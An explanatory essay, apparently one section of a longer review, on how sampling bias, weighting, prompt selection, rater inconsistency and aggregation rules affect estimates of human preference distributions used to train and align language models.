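To derive the formula above, let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, so that its average is f = n/N. The error equals the covariance of R and the preference, divided by f. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρσ√(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives ρσ√((1 − f)/f). The result holds however people came to take part, but it assumes that the data record their preferences correctly.

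Now take a population of 200 million, a million raters, a ρ of 0.005 and a σ of 0.5:

0.005 × √(199,000,000/1,000,000) × 0.5 ≈ 0.035

The estimate is off by about 3.5 percentage points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which is 3.5 points when n is about 200. A million self-selected raters are therefore about as informative on this question as 200 people chosen at random.

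If half the population prefers caution, a correlation of 0.005 means that about 5.4 in every thousand of those people took part, compared with 4.6 in every thousand of the others. Few developers would notice such a small difference in who signs up. But an analyst who treated the million raters as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.1 points, about a thirty-fifth of the actual error. As the data grow, the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong answer, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

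A larger sample may not reduce the error. With ρ fixed, doubling the raters to two million would cut the error to 2.5 points, equivalent to adding about 200 randomly chosen people. But ρ need not stay fixed. If the second million sign up for the same reasons as the first, the mix of raters won't change, and neither will the error. The exception is a sample that covers nearly everybody. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a 99% sample would be almost exactly right despite some bias, but warns against applying this intuition to large datasets that fall well short of 99%.

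Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election, where the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey was about −0.005. At that level, reports from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election result gave the true vote. It cannot be calculated from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample took part. No election will measure how much a population cares about candour, so the correlation cannot be calculated this way for that preference.

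The formula applies to the whole preference distribution as well as to a single share. For any threshold t, the analyst can code each person as 1 if their weight on candour is above t and 0 otherwise, so each threshold has its own ρ. If people with extreme tastes on both sides are more willing to rate, the share above 0.5 could be correct while the shares near both ends are too large, and a clustered population would look more divided than it is.

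### Weighting by group

Analysts usually try to remove such errors by giving some raters more weight than others. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the raters but only 50% of the population, and group B makes up the rest of each. If 30% of A and 70% of B prefer the cautious answer, the raw estimate is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

To match the population, the analyst counts each rater from A as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a person and each rater from B as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 people. The estimate becomes

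0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%

The same weights work for a histogram of preference weights, or for the share choosing the candid answer at each threshold.

The correction fails if B's raters differ from the rest of B. Suppose B consists of older people, and the few who rate answers online are unusually cautious. Perhaps 70% of them prefer the cautious answer, but only 50% of all older people do. The true figure for the population is then 40%. The raw estimate of 38% was close, partly by luck. The weighted estimate is 50%, which is 10 points too high, because counting each of B's raters as 2.5 people amplifies their unusual caution.

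Weighting reduces precision even when it works, because the result depends heavily on a few raters. With the weights above, 1,000 raters give roughly the precision of 640 equally weighted ones. When Zou adjusted her sample of 1,999 respondents for age, education and industry, its precision fell to that of about 1,300 equally weighted respondents. A lighter adjustment that left out industry gave the precision of about 1,800.

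The assumption that members of a group are similar is more plausible for smaller groups, but smaller groups contain fewer raters. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a group defined by age, gender and religion together may have far fewer respondents than one defined by age alone. They also note that the simple formula requires groups that don't overlap. If an analyst added the average for women to the average for older people, older women would count twice. Many surveys avoid tiny groups by matching the totals for each characteristic separately, but this doesn't ensure that the combinations match too.

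*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses a statistical model to compensate for the shortage of raters in small groups. The data are judgments of 28 language models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each language model gets an overall score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Adjustments based on little data stay close to zero, and the final scores average over the groups in census proportions. This makes good use of sparse data, but because the adjustments are only added together, the method would miss a preference peculiar to, say, young conservatives. All the participants came through Prolific, where Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work. Using census proportions can correct the share of people over 55 in the sample, but it can't correct for differences between people over 55 who use Prolific and those who don't.

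### How well demographics predict preferences

Weighting by age or ethnicity changes an estimate only if people of different ages or ethnicities want different things. In Petrova and colleagues' data, a language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One of Mistral's models ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, but a sample of mostly young people would probably have ranked the wrong model first.

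Other studies find much weaker links. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that 550 raters, mainly American and British, chose similarly between possible actions regardless of demographic group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which studies how individuals perceive texts, found no relevant association between raters' backgrounds and their ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), short written descriptions of a rater's values carried more information about that person's ratings than demographics did. Grouping raters by these descriptions explained more than grouping them by the most predictive demographic characteristics.

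Disagreement within groups is also large. In the YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues placed people on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. All five countries had substantial numbers of people in all four resulting combinations. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of PRISM conversations in which seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists. Individuals' preferences still differed within clusters like this one, where everyone had asked the same thing.

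An unrepresentative sample can bias the estimate even if demographics predict little about preferences. Having too many young raters would then do little harm by itself, but weighting by demographics would not help much either, and it cannot remove a direct link between preference and participation. Suppose people who want cautious answers are equally common at every age, and at every age are less willing than others to try chatbots. The sample would include too few of them, and weighting by age would leave the estimate unchanged.

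Adjusting for characteristics more closely related to the preferences would be better, such as how often people use AI, how much they trust it, or what they value. PRISM's participants answered such questions before they rated anything. To use the answers for weighting, an analyst would also need to know how common each answer is in the target population, and censuses don't collect this information.

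Even where group differences are modest, choosing raters from one group can affect everyone else. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with PRISM's matched American sample. They drew 100 people, either at random or from a single group, and found the language model those people rated highest on average. They then calculated how well that model suited everybody. Drawing only men tended to produce a worse choice for the population as a whole than drawing from the full sample. Drawing only white people seemed to produce a slightly better choice on average, but a worse one for people who weren't white. Samples of 10 or 20 people were more likely than samples of 100 to pick a poor model.

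### Panels chosen by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies correct an unbalanced pool of volunteers differently. They draw a panel by lot (sortition), but allow only panels that meet quotas for each group. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, February 2026) applies this method to training language models.

The panel was drawn from the 1,394 PRISM participants who had supplied usable comparisons, with quotas to match American adults on seven characteristics: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. An algorithm then designed a lottery over the panels that met the quotas. The lottery made the lowest chance of selection for any participant as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

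Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel of 145 and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of being drawn. They prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the average of the Hard Panel's objective over all possible draws.

In simple cases this is the same as weighting by group. If a pool has 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and a panel of 20 must include ten from each, each member of A has a one in eight chance of selection and each member of B has a one in two chance. Each member of B therefore counts four times as much as each member of A. Weighting the pool so that each group counts for half gives the same ratio, with weights of 2.5 for B and 0.625 for A.

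They trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compared them with the untrained original and a version trained on PRISM's matched American sample. The test used 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to every question five times, giving 15,000 rankings. A model's score in the table is the average number of the other four models it beat.

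| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, while the Soft Panel model beat it only 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

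The Soft Panel's two-point advantage is the better measure of demographic weighting's effect, because both models learned from the same comparisons. But it doesn't isolate that effect, because the Soft Panel also gave each rater's comparisons the same total influence before applying the demographic weights, while the unweighted version gave more influence to raters who made more comparisons.

The Hard Panel's larger advantage is harder to explain. If the two objectives are equal on average, better representation alone shouldn't put one so far ahead of the other. Sana and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps, so the Hard Panel model went through its small dataset about 20 times and the unweighted model through its large one twice. When they retrained the Hard Panel model with fewer steps, it still came first, though by a slightly smaller margin. But they trained none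 of the five models on 145 raters picked without quotas, a comparison that would have shown whether the quotas caused the advantage.

There was also only one Hard Panel. The published confidence intervals reflect variation in the rankings, so they don't show how a different panel of 145 people would have performed. The panel matched American adults in characteristics such as the proportions of married people and graduates, but most of its members lived elsewhere. Only 56 came from the American part of PRISM, and 27 came from the British part. If British and American graduates want different things from a chatbot, the quotas cannot correct for it.

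### Checking volunteers against a random sample

Analysts can't tell from the raters' data alone how self-selection has affected it, so the most direct check is to ask a small random sample some of the same questions. A company that wants to describe its own users can draw this sample from its list of accounts. With a thousand randomly chosen users, the estimate of each pairwise share would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, less than half the error from the million raters in the example above. Comparing the two groups' answers at each threshold would show roughly where the volunteers' distribution is distorted. Meng recommends that analysts who combine such sources give the small, high-quality one far more weight than its size suggests.

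Not everyone will answer. If 60% of the invited users respond and half of those prefer the cautious answer, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on what the other 40% prefer. The company could narrow that range by randomly choosing some of the users who didn't respond and paying them enough to take part.

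## What must hold of the questions and the answers?

Even a perfectly representative sample of raters can produce the wrong distribution if the raters' tastes affect which questions they answer, or if their answers don't reflect their tastes.

### When raters write their own prompts

On Chatbot Arena, the person who judges two answers also wrote the prompt. Raters' interests therefore determine which comparisons they make, and people with different interests may also differ in how much they value candour.

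Suppose the split population asks a chatbot about business and health. For people with a weight of 0.9 on candour, 80% of their prompts are about business, and for people with a weight of 0.1, 80% are about health. Everyone sends the same number of prompts, and each person's weight is the same for both topics. But the pairs of answers differ between topics, so anyone with a weight above 0.25 prefers the more candid answer on business, while only people with a weight above 0.75 prefer it on health.

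Half the population is above each threshold, so half should choose the candid answer on each topic. The shares look very different when people write their own prompts:

| Topic | Threshold | Candid share, own prompts | Candid share, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.25 | 80% | 50% |
| Health | 0.75 | 20% | 50% |

Nobody is between the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, but an analyst who relied on people's own prompts would put 60% of them there, with 20% below and 20% above. The analyst might instead conclude, also wrongly, that people want candour about business and caution about health.

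If the two thresholds were swapped, 80% of people would appear to be above 0.75 but only 20% above 0.25. That is impossible, so the analyst would at least notice a problem.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give an example of what statisticians call confounding, in which medical experts ask about niche topics and also like answers full of technical detail. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) similarly describes the pair of answers in a comparison as a treatment, the rater's choice as the outcome and the prompt as a possible confounder.

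Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which observed choices can be used to infer what people would choose if someone else picked the question. The main ones are that the prompts and answers people judge are unrelated to their preferences, and that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. If the analyst knows each rater's type, both conditions need only hold within each type.

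The researchers used Anthropic's HH dataset to test what happens when these conditions fail. Some simulated raters cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The researchers varied how often raters judged the type of prompt that matched their concern, and gave three reward models each rater's concern as an input.

When raters and prompts were perfectly matched in the training data, all three models scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, such as predicting how a rater who cared about helpfulness would judge answers to a harmful request. Guessing would score 50%. The models did better as the training data included more mismatches. Training a model to ignore the type of prompt also helped, but it couldn't replace the missing comparisons.

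### Assigning questions and reweighting answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population as the gold standard. In the example above, random allocation would give each topic an equal mix of people who favour candour and people who favour caution, so both shares would be 50%.

Random assignment can also spread judgments evenly. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), crowdworkers compared 306 cases in pairs. For most comparisons, a program excluded the cases a worker had already seen, found the 30 remaining cases with the fewest comparisons so far, and drew two of them at random. One request in ten could instead show one of 30 preselected pairs, which let the researchers measure agreement. Of the cases not in those pairs, all but one appeared in 50 to 53 comparisons.

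If some people are more likely than others to get a question, the analyst can correct for this with the same inverse weighting used for unequal chances of becoming a rater. If a developer gives a business prompt to 80% of accountants and 20% of nurses, each accountant's answer counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each nurse's answer counts 1/0.2 = 5 times.

When people choose their own prompts, the analyst has to estimate these probabilities from recorded characteristics such as profession. The same limits apply as when weighting raters. Within each profession, people's choice of topic must be unrelated to their taste for candour, and some nurses must ask about business.

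A similar method can correct for which answers people saw. *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback on one model's answers to evaluate another model. If the old model gave an answer 10% of the time and the new one would give it 30% of the time, feedback on that answer counts three times as much. The paper adjusts the probabilities for length to make long and short answers comparable. The usual proof that weighting removes the bias requires the unadjusted probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover this version.

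A drawback of assigning prompts at random is that people judge answers to questions they would never ask and may not care about. A compromise is to let raters write most of their prompts, choose the pairs of answers at random, and add a few prompts that everyone receives. The shared prompts would show whether preferences differ between topics because the same people want different things on each topic, or because different people ask about each one.

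### How many independent judgments?

Suppose a fraction p of the population prefers one answer to another, and m independently drawn raters compare them. The share of raters who prefer that answer is an unbiased estimate of p, with variance

p(1 − p)/m

as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Judging with Confidence*. If people divide evenly, 100 raters give a standard error of 5 percentage points. With four raters, as in MultiPref, it is 25 points, so the share for any one pair is very imprecise.

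With a fixed budget, a developer can ask many people about a few pairs or a few people about many pairs. In *Judging with Confidence*, models trained to predict pairwise shares were more accurate when trained on 50,000 prompts with one judgment each than on 5,000 prompts with ten each. But the training methods also differed, and the judgments came from a language model playing randomly chosen personas.

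The formula assumes that each judgment comes from a different, independently drawn person. Real datasets often contain many judgments from a few people. Suppose 90 raters make 10 comparisons each and another 10 raters make 210 each. The prolific raters are a tenth of the people but supply 70% of the comparisons. If they choose the cautious answer 80% of the time and everyone else does so 40% of the time, the share in the pooled data is

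0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

Averaging each person's answers first, and then averaging over people, gives

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%

The 44% figure describes the group of raters, while the 68% figure mostly describes ten of them. Anonymous data don't allow this correction.

Different people's judgments can also be related, for example if they work for the same employer, follow the same guidelines or work under the same conditions. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar judgments within such a cluster are. It is zero if members of a cluster are no more alike than strangers, and one if they always agree. If n raters belong to clusters of size c and each makes one judgment, the effective sample size is

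n/(1 + (c − 1)ρ)

The denominator arises because each judgment is correlated with the c − 1 others in its cluster. Averaging within a cluster cancels only the variation that its members don't share.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case with 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a within-cluster correlation ρ of 0.1. The effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48 independent raters. If people divide evenly between two answers, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent raters.

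Hiring more people from the same five employers would barely help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 50, the number of clusters divided by ρ. Hiring 20 people from each of 50 employers would keep the total at 1,000 raters but raise the effective sample size to about 345.

The formula also applies to several judgments by one person. HH contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters. If each rater made the same number of comparisons, and the same rater's choices between candid and cautious answers had a correlation of 0.2, the dataset would give as much information about how often people choose caution as about 570 independent judgments.

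### Which answers people compare

Some pairs of answers reveal nothing about people's weights. If one answer is both more candid and more cautious than the other, everybody should choose it whatever their w. We could therefore learn little about how people trade candour against caution from a dataset that pairs good answers with bad ones, even if it were very large.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured a related problem. They created raters who cared about truthfulness and, three times as much, about following instructions. Then they varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training answers. They tested the resulting reward models on new answers with the same correlation, and on answers where truthfulness and following instructions tended to conflict:

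| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on answers like those in training would hardly notice the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset from which the researchers took their examples.

The mix of answers also affects the ranking a developer gets from fitting a single reward function to everyone's comparisons. The fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to an alternative, and this average depends on which alternatives are common.

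Suppose 55% of people give candour a weight of 0.9 and 45% give it a weight of 0.45. From best to worst, the larger group ranks the answers about the business plan blunt, middling, guarded, and the smaller group ranks them middling, guarded, blunt. An answer compared with a copy of itself wins half the time.

| Answer | Against blunt | Against middling | Against guarded | Borda count, equal mix | Borda count, 5% guarded |
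|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 50% | 55% | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| Middling | 45% | 50% | 100% | 65% | 50% |
| Guarded | 45% | 0% | 50% | 32% | 24% |

The middling answer comes first if the three answers are equally common. If only 5% of the alternatives are guarded and the rest are evenly divided, the blunt answer comes first. The order changes when guarded answers make up 10% of the alternatives, even though the guarded answer is nobody's favourite and nobody's preferences have changed. More data wouldn't help, because each ranking is correct for its own mix of alternatives.

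Shirali and colleagues studied how often this could happen with real opinions. They took 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center and grouped respondents by political leaning. They estimated how highly each group valued each option from the share of the group that picked it. From these estimates, they calculated how often each option would beat each of the others in a comparison, and ranked the options by Borda count, treating every option as equally common.

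Finally, they searched for the smallest change in the mix that would reverse the ranking of any two options while keeping every option in use. Such a change existed for 306 questions, or 20%, and for 136 of these it could change which option came first. In half of the cases where a reversal was possible, moving less than 23% of the mix between options was enough.

In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With an equal mix of political groups, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, though it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting 20% of the mix changed which option had the highest Borda count.

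The respondents never compared two options, so these results depend on the formula that converts their answers into comparisons. The analysis also treats everyone with the same political leaning as alike, and a different grouping might produce a different count. On most questions, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking. Shirali and colleagues think this may be because the political groups answered similarly. If everyone had the same scores, the mix of groups wouldn't affect the ranking.

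An estimate of the preference distribution avoids this problem. The share of people with a weight above 0.25 does not depend on how often the analyst asks about that threshold, although asking less often makes the estimate less precise.

### Do answers express preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train models on human comparisons, but a rater has to choose an answer even if they have no view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters have a view before deciding how to combine their answers. They draw on decades of survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that many people's answers to political questions changed almost at random when interviewers returned months later.

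Responses to preference questions can be divided into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever seems important to the rater at the time. A measurement artifact comes from a mistake, such as misreading the answer. Only a genuine preference reflects a settled view, though that view may be weak.

To look for inconsistent ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They used a computer program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

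The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, compared with 20% of pairs overall. For the gap to be this large, raters with many similar pairs must have been more consistent than the rest.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

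These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the 44 cases include only ratings that changed. The classification also depended partly on the researchers' view of whether the content could support a real preference. PRISM's participants scored several models' answers to an opening prompt at once, so they might have had good reason to give a plain greeting a lower score when it appeared next to a better one.

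PluriHarms provides a clearer test of wording. It included three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning but different wording. Raters' harm scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder one 7.9% of the time.

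Like other errors, random answers make a population look more divided than it is. If a fifth of raters in the clustered population answered at random, an analyst would wrongly put 10% of people below 0.25 and another 10% above 0.75.

Repeating the questions would again expose the problem, because these raters would reverse half their answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent raters from PluriHarms would flip the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments and won't average out.

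But this may partly reflect the limits of the scale. Someone who scores almost everything above 85 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone with moderate views. Dropping inconsistent raters could then remove people with moderate views and distort the distribution in a new way. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the resulting reward models. They also found that raters' demographics and attitudes explained little of their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

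### What raters are told

The instructions given to raters can determine the weights that an analyst later finds. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) told raters to judge correctness first, and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the answers were otherwise tied. This is sensible for checking whether a model's answers are correct, but an analyst who treated these comparisons as personal preferences would conclude that everyone put nearly all their weight on correctness, including raters who would accept a small error for a clearer answer.

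Vague instructions can also make raters disagree even when they weight every criterion identically. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal these differences, because each rater would apply the same interpretation again. Interviewing raters or checking whether different groups use the word differently might reveal them.

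A developer who wants to measure people's weights should therefore define the criteria but leave the weights to the raters. One way to do this is to ask raters for their overall preference and for their preference on each criterion separately, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did with simulated people. Raters also need a way to say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to surveys can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

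### The conditions raters work under

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stressful work could change what raters prefer. They suggest that people who spend long periods with distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional support over ones that move on to practical advice. If many raters work under similar conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

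In their model, a fraction f of comparisons come from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a certain answer by δ. That answer's pairwise share therefore rises by fδ. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, the share rises by 3 percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring raters from more employers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this shift if conditions were equally stressful at all of them.

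Training can amplify a small shift. On the Bradley–Terry scale, moving from 50% to 53% corresponds to a lead of about 0.12 points. If β is 20, as in the earlier example of training on reward, that lead multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 11.

None of the quantities in this argument was measured in people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation between such raters, and that their values for f and δ are only illustrative. The size of any effect on deployed models is also unknown. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it's unclear how many of those workers also compare answers for training.

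The proposed pilot study would examine the emotional style of models' answers, so it couldn't show whether strain had caused that style. A developer would learn more from an experiment that randomly varied the length of raters' shifts or the number of distressing prompts they saw, then gave all raters the same comparisons.

### When people change their minds

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, counting a switch to "about the same" as a change. The figure was 74% for answers they had called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could easily be due to chance.

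The researchers then trained and tested their model on only the strong preferences. That may help to predict clear choices, but it would estimate a distribution poorly, because it leaves out people who are nearly indifferent and makes the rest look more divided.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study on a different kind of decision. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight characteristics such as time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

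Participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They changed more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. The true rates could be higher, because some of the 1,410 people who began the study failed attention checks or left early, and they may have been less consistent.

Such changes don't necessarily mean that people's weights have changed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with constant weights who favours one patient by 1.4 points would still choose the other about 20% of the time, and more often if the gap were smaller.

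But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models for two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Random errors at a constant rate would make the models disagree, but wouldn't make the disagreement grow with time. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning and consider fewer characteristics, while others' choices became less predictable.

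Reflection can change people's views too. When the interviewer for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) asked participants for their reasons, two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents mattered. Keswani and colleagues therefore ask whether an AI system should follow people's earlier preferences, their later ones or some combination. If someone's preferences changed because they were tired, the system should probably follow neither, but choices alone don't show why someone changed.

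A distribution can be more stable than the individuals in it. If as many people become more cautious as become more candid, the distribution may stay the same. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its comparisons into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement.

This shows that an overall estimate can be reproducible even if individual answers are noisy. But it can't rule out errors that affect both halves equally, such as those from misleading instructions. It also concerns average preferences, and random errors that cancel out in an average can still widen the estimated distribution.

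### Strategic answers

Raters who know how a developer will use their answers may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the developer sets a shared chatbot's candour slider to the average of the weights reported by the clustered population. A person with a weight of 0.52 wants a setting of 0.52, and can pull the average upwards by reporting a weight of 1. If everyone thinks this way, people with weights above 0.5 report 1 and those with weights below 0.5 report 0.

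The average is still 0.5, so the chatbot behaves as it would have if everyone had been honest. But the reported distribution puts half the population at each extreme, although everyone's true weight is within 0.05 of the middle.

Using the median would remove this incentive. Someone whose preferred weight is above the median doesn't change the result by reporting a higher one, and reporting one below the median could only move the result further from what they want. So the rule for combining answers can affect whether the data describe the population accurately.

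*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to training on comparisons. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can benefit from misreporting their preferences, whatever data the other raters supply. A weaker version allows a rater to gain up to a small amount, ε. The analysis assumes that the raters represent the population, so honest answers alone wouldn't correct an unrepresentative sample.

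Most paid raters probably have little reason to answer strategically. They may not know how the developer combines their answers, and one person among 1,000 who reported 1 instead of 0.52 would move the average by less than 0.0005. Organised groups have more influence, and a company whose model competes on a public leaderboard has more to gain. Consistency checks might not catch them, because someone trying to mislead the developer can give the same false answer every time.

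## How can a distribution guide one deployed system?

A preference distribution describes how people disagree but doesn't determine how a system should respond. The designer also needs a rule for turning many people's preferences into one system's answers, and reasonable rules can produce different answers for the same population.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with a system that summarises texts. Three groups of equal size score the summaries by length:

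| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group that wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group that slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A designer who wants the highest average would choose short or long summaries, which tie for it. A designer who wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible would choose medium, the only length that gives everyone some benefit. A third designer might pick a person at random for each request and follow that person's first choice, which produces each length a third of the time. The first two groups would average 1.67 and the third 0.33, for an overall average of 1.22.

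Majority voting also selects medium, because two of the three groups prefer it to short and two prefer it to long. The usual fitted reward function ranks medium first too, but if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, medium beats each of the other lengths only 50.3% of the time. Shirali and colleagues count this as a fault, since no group strongly favours medium summaries.

The rules also need different information.

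| Rule | Result here | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Short or long | Each answer's mean score, in units that are comparable between people |
| Best result for the worst-off | Medium | Every group's scores, with comparable units and zero points, but not the groups' sizes |
| Majority vote | Medium | Pairwise shares |
| Sampling by first choice | A third each | The share of people who rank each answer first |
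| Letting each user choose | Everyone's favourite | Each user's own choice |

Letting users choose gives an average score of 3, far higher than any other rule gives. The other rules matter when the system can't ask users what they want, or when everyone has to get the same answer.

The worst-off rule is hard to apply to an estimated distribution because its result depends on whether rare types of people exist at all. Even if 99.8% of people wanted long summaries, the rule would still select medium ones, because the few others would get nothing from long ones. Their existence is hard to establish, since Dong and Zeng's estimates were least accurate at the extremes and careless answers can make extreme types appear where there are none.

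### When the mean is enough

The clustered and split populations gave every answer the same average worth because their mean weights were equal. The same reasoning works for any number of shared criteria. If person i puts weight wᵢⱼ on criterion j, and an answer scores sⱼ on it, the answer's average worth to n people is

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ = Σⱼ w̄ⱼsⱼ

where w̄ⱼ is the mean weight on criterion j. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) calls the mean weights a "sufficient statistic" for fine-tuning. Nothing else about the distribution affects which model is best on average. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model makes no difference, because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

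A designer who only wants to maximise the average can skip most of the work of estimating a distribution. The distribution beyond its average matters for applying other rules and for seeing who gains and loses.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, provide a convenient way to see this. They summarise a model's behaviour by its "impact", the average amount it adds on each criterion compared with choosing between two options at random. A person's benefit is their weights multiplied by that impact. Suppose a chatbot adds 0.2 in candour and loses 0.1 in caution. A person with weight w on candour then gains

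0.2w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.3w − 0.1

The average gain is 0.05 in both the clustered population and the split one. Everyone in the clustered population benefits. In the split population, half the people gain 0.17 and the other half lose 0.07. A designer who refuses to make anybody worse off could deploy this chatbot for the clustered population but not for the split one, and the mean weights wouldn't show the difference.

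The result requires people's scores to be linear in the criteria, although Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the criteria can include complicated features of an answer. It also requires the system to treat everyone alike, because the benefit of a switch between blunt and guarded replies depends on how much people's preferences vary.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 is a well-known defence of considering only sums of people's scores. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles meet the standard conditions for maximising expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society's preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society also treats people symmetrically, the weights are equal.

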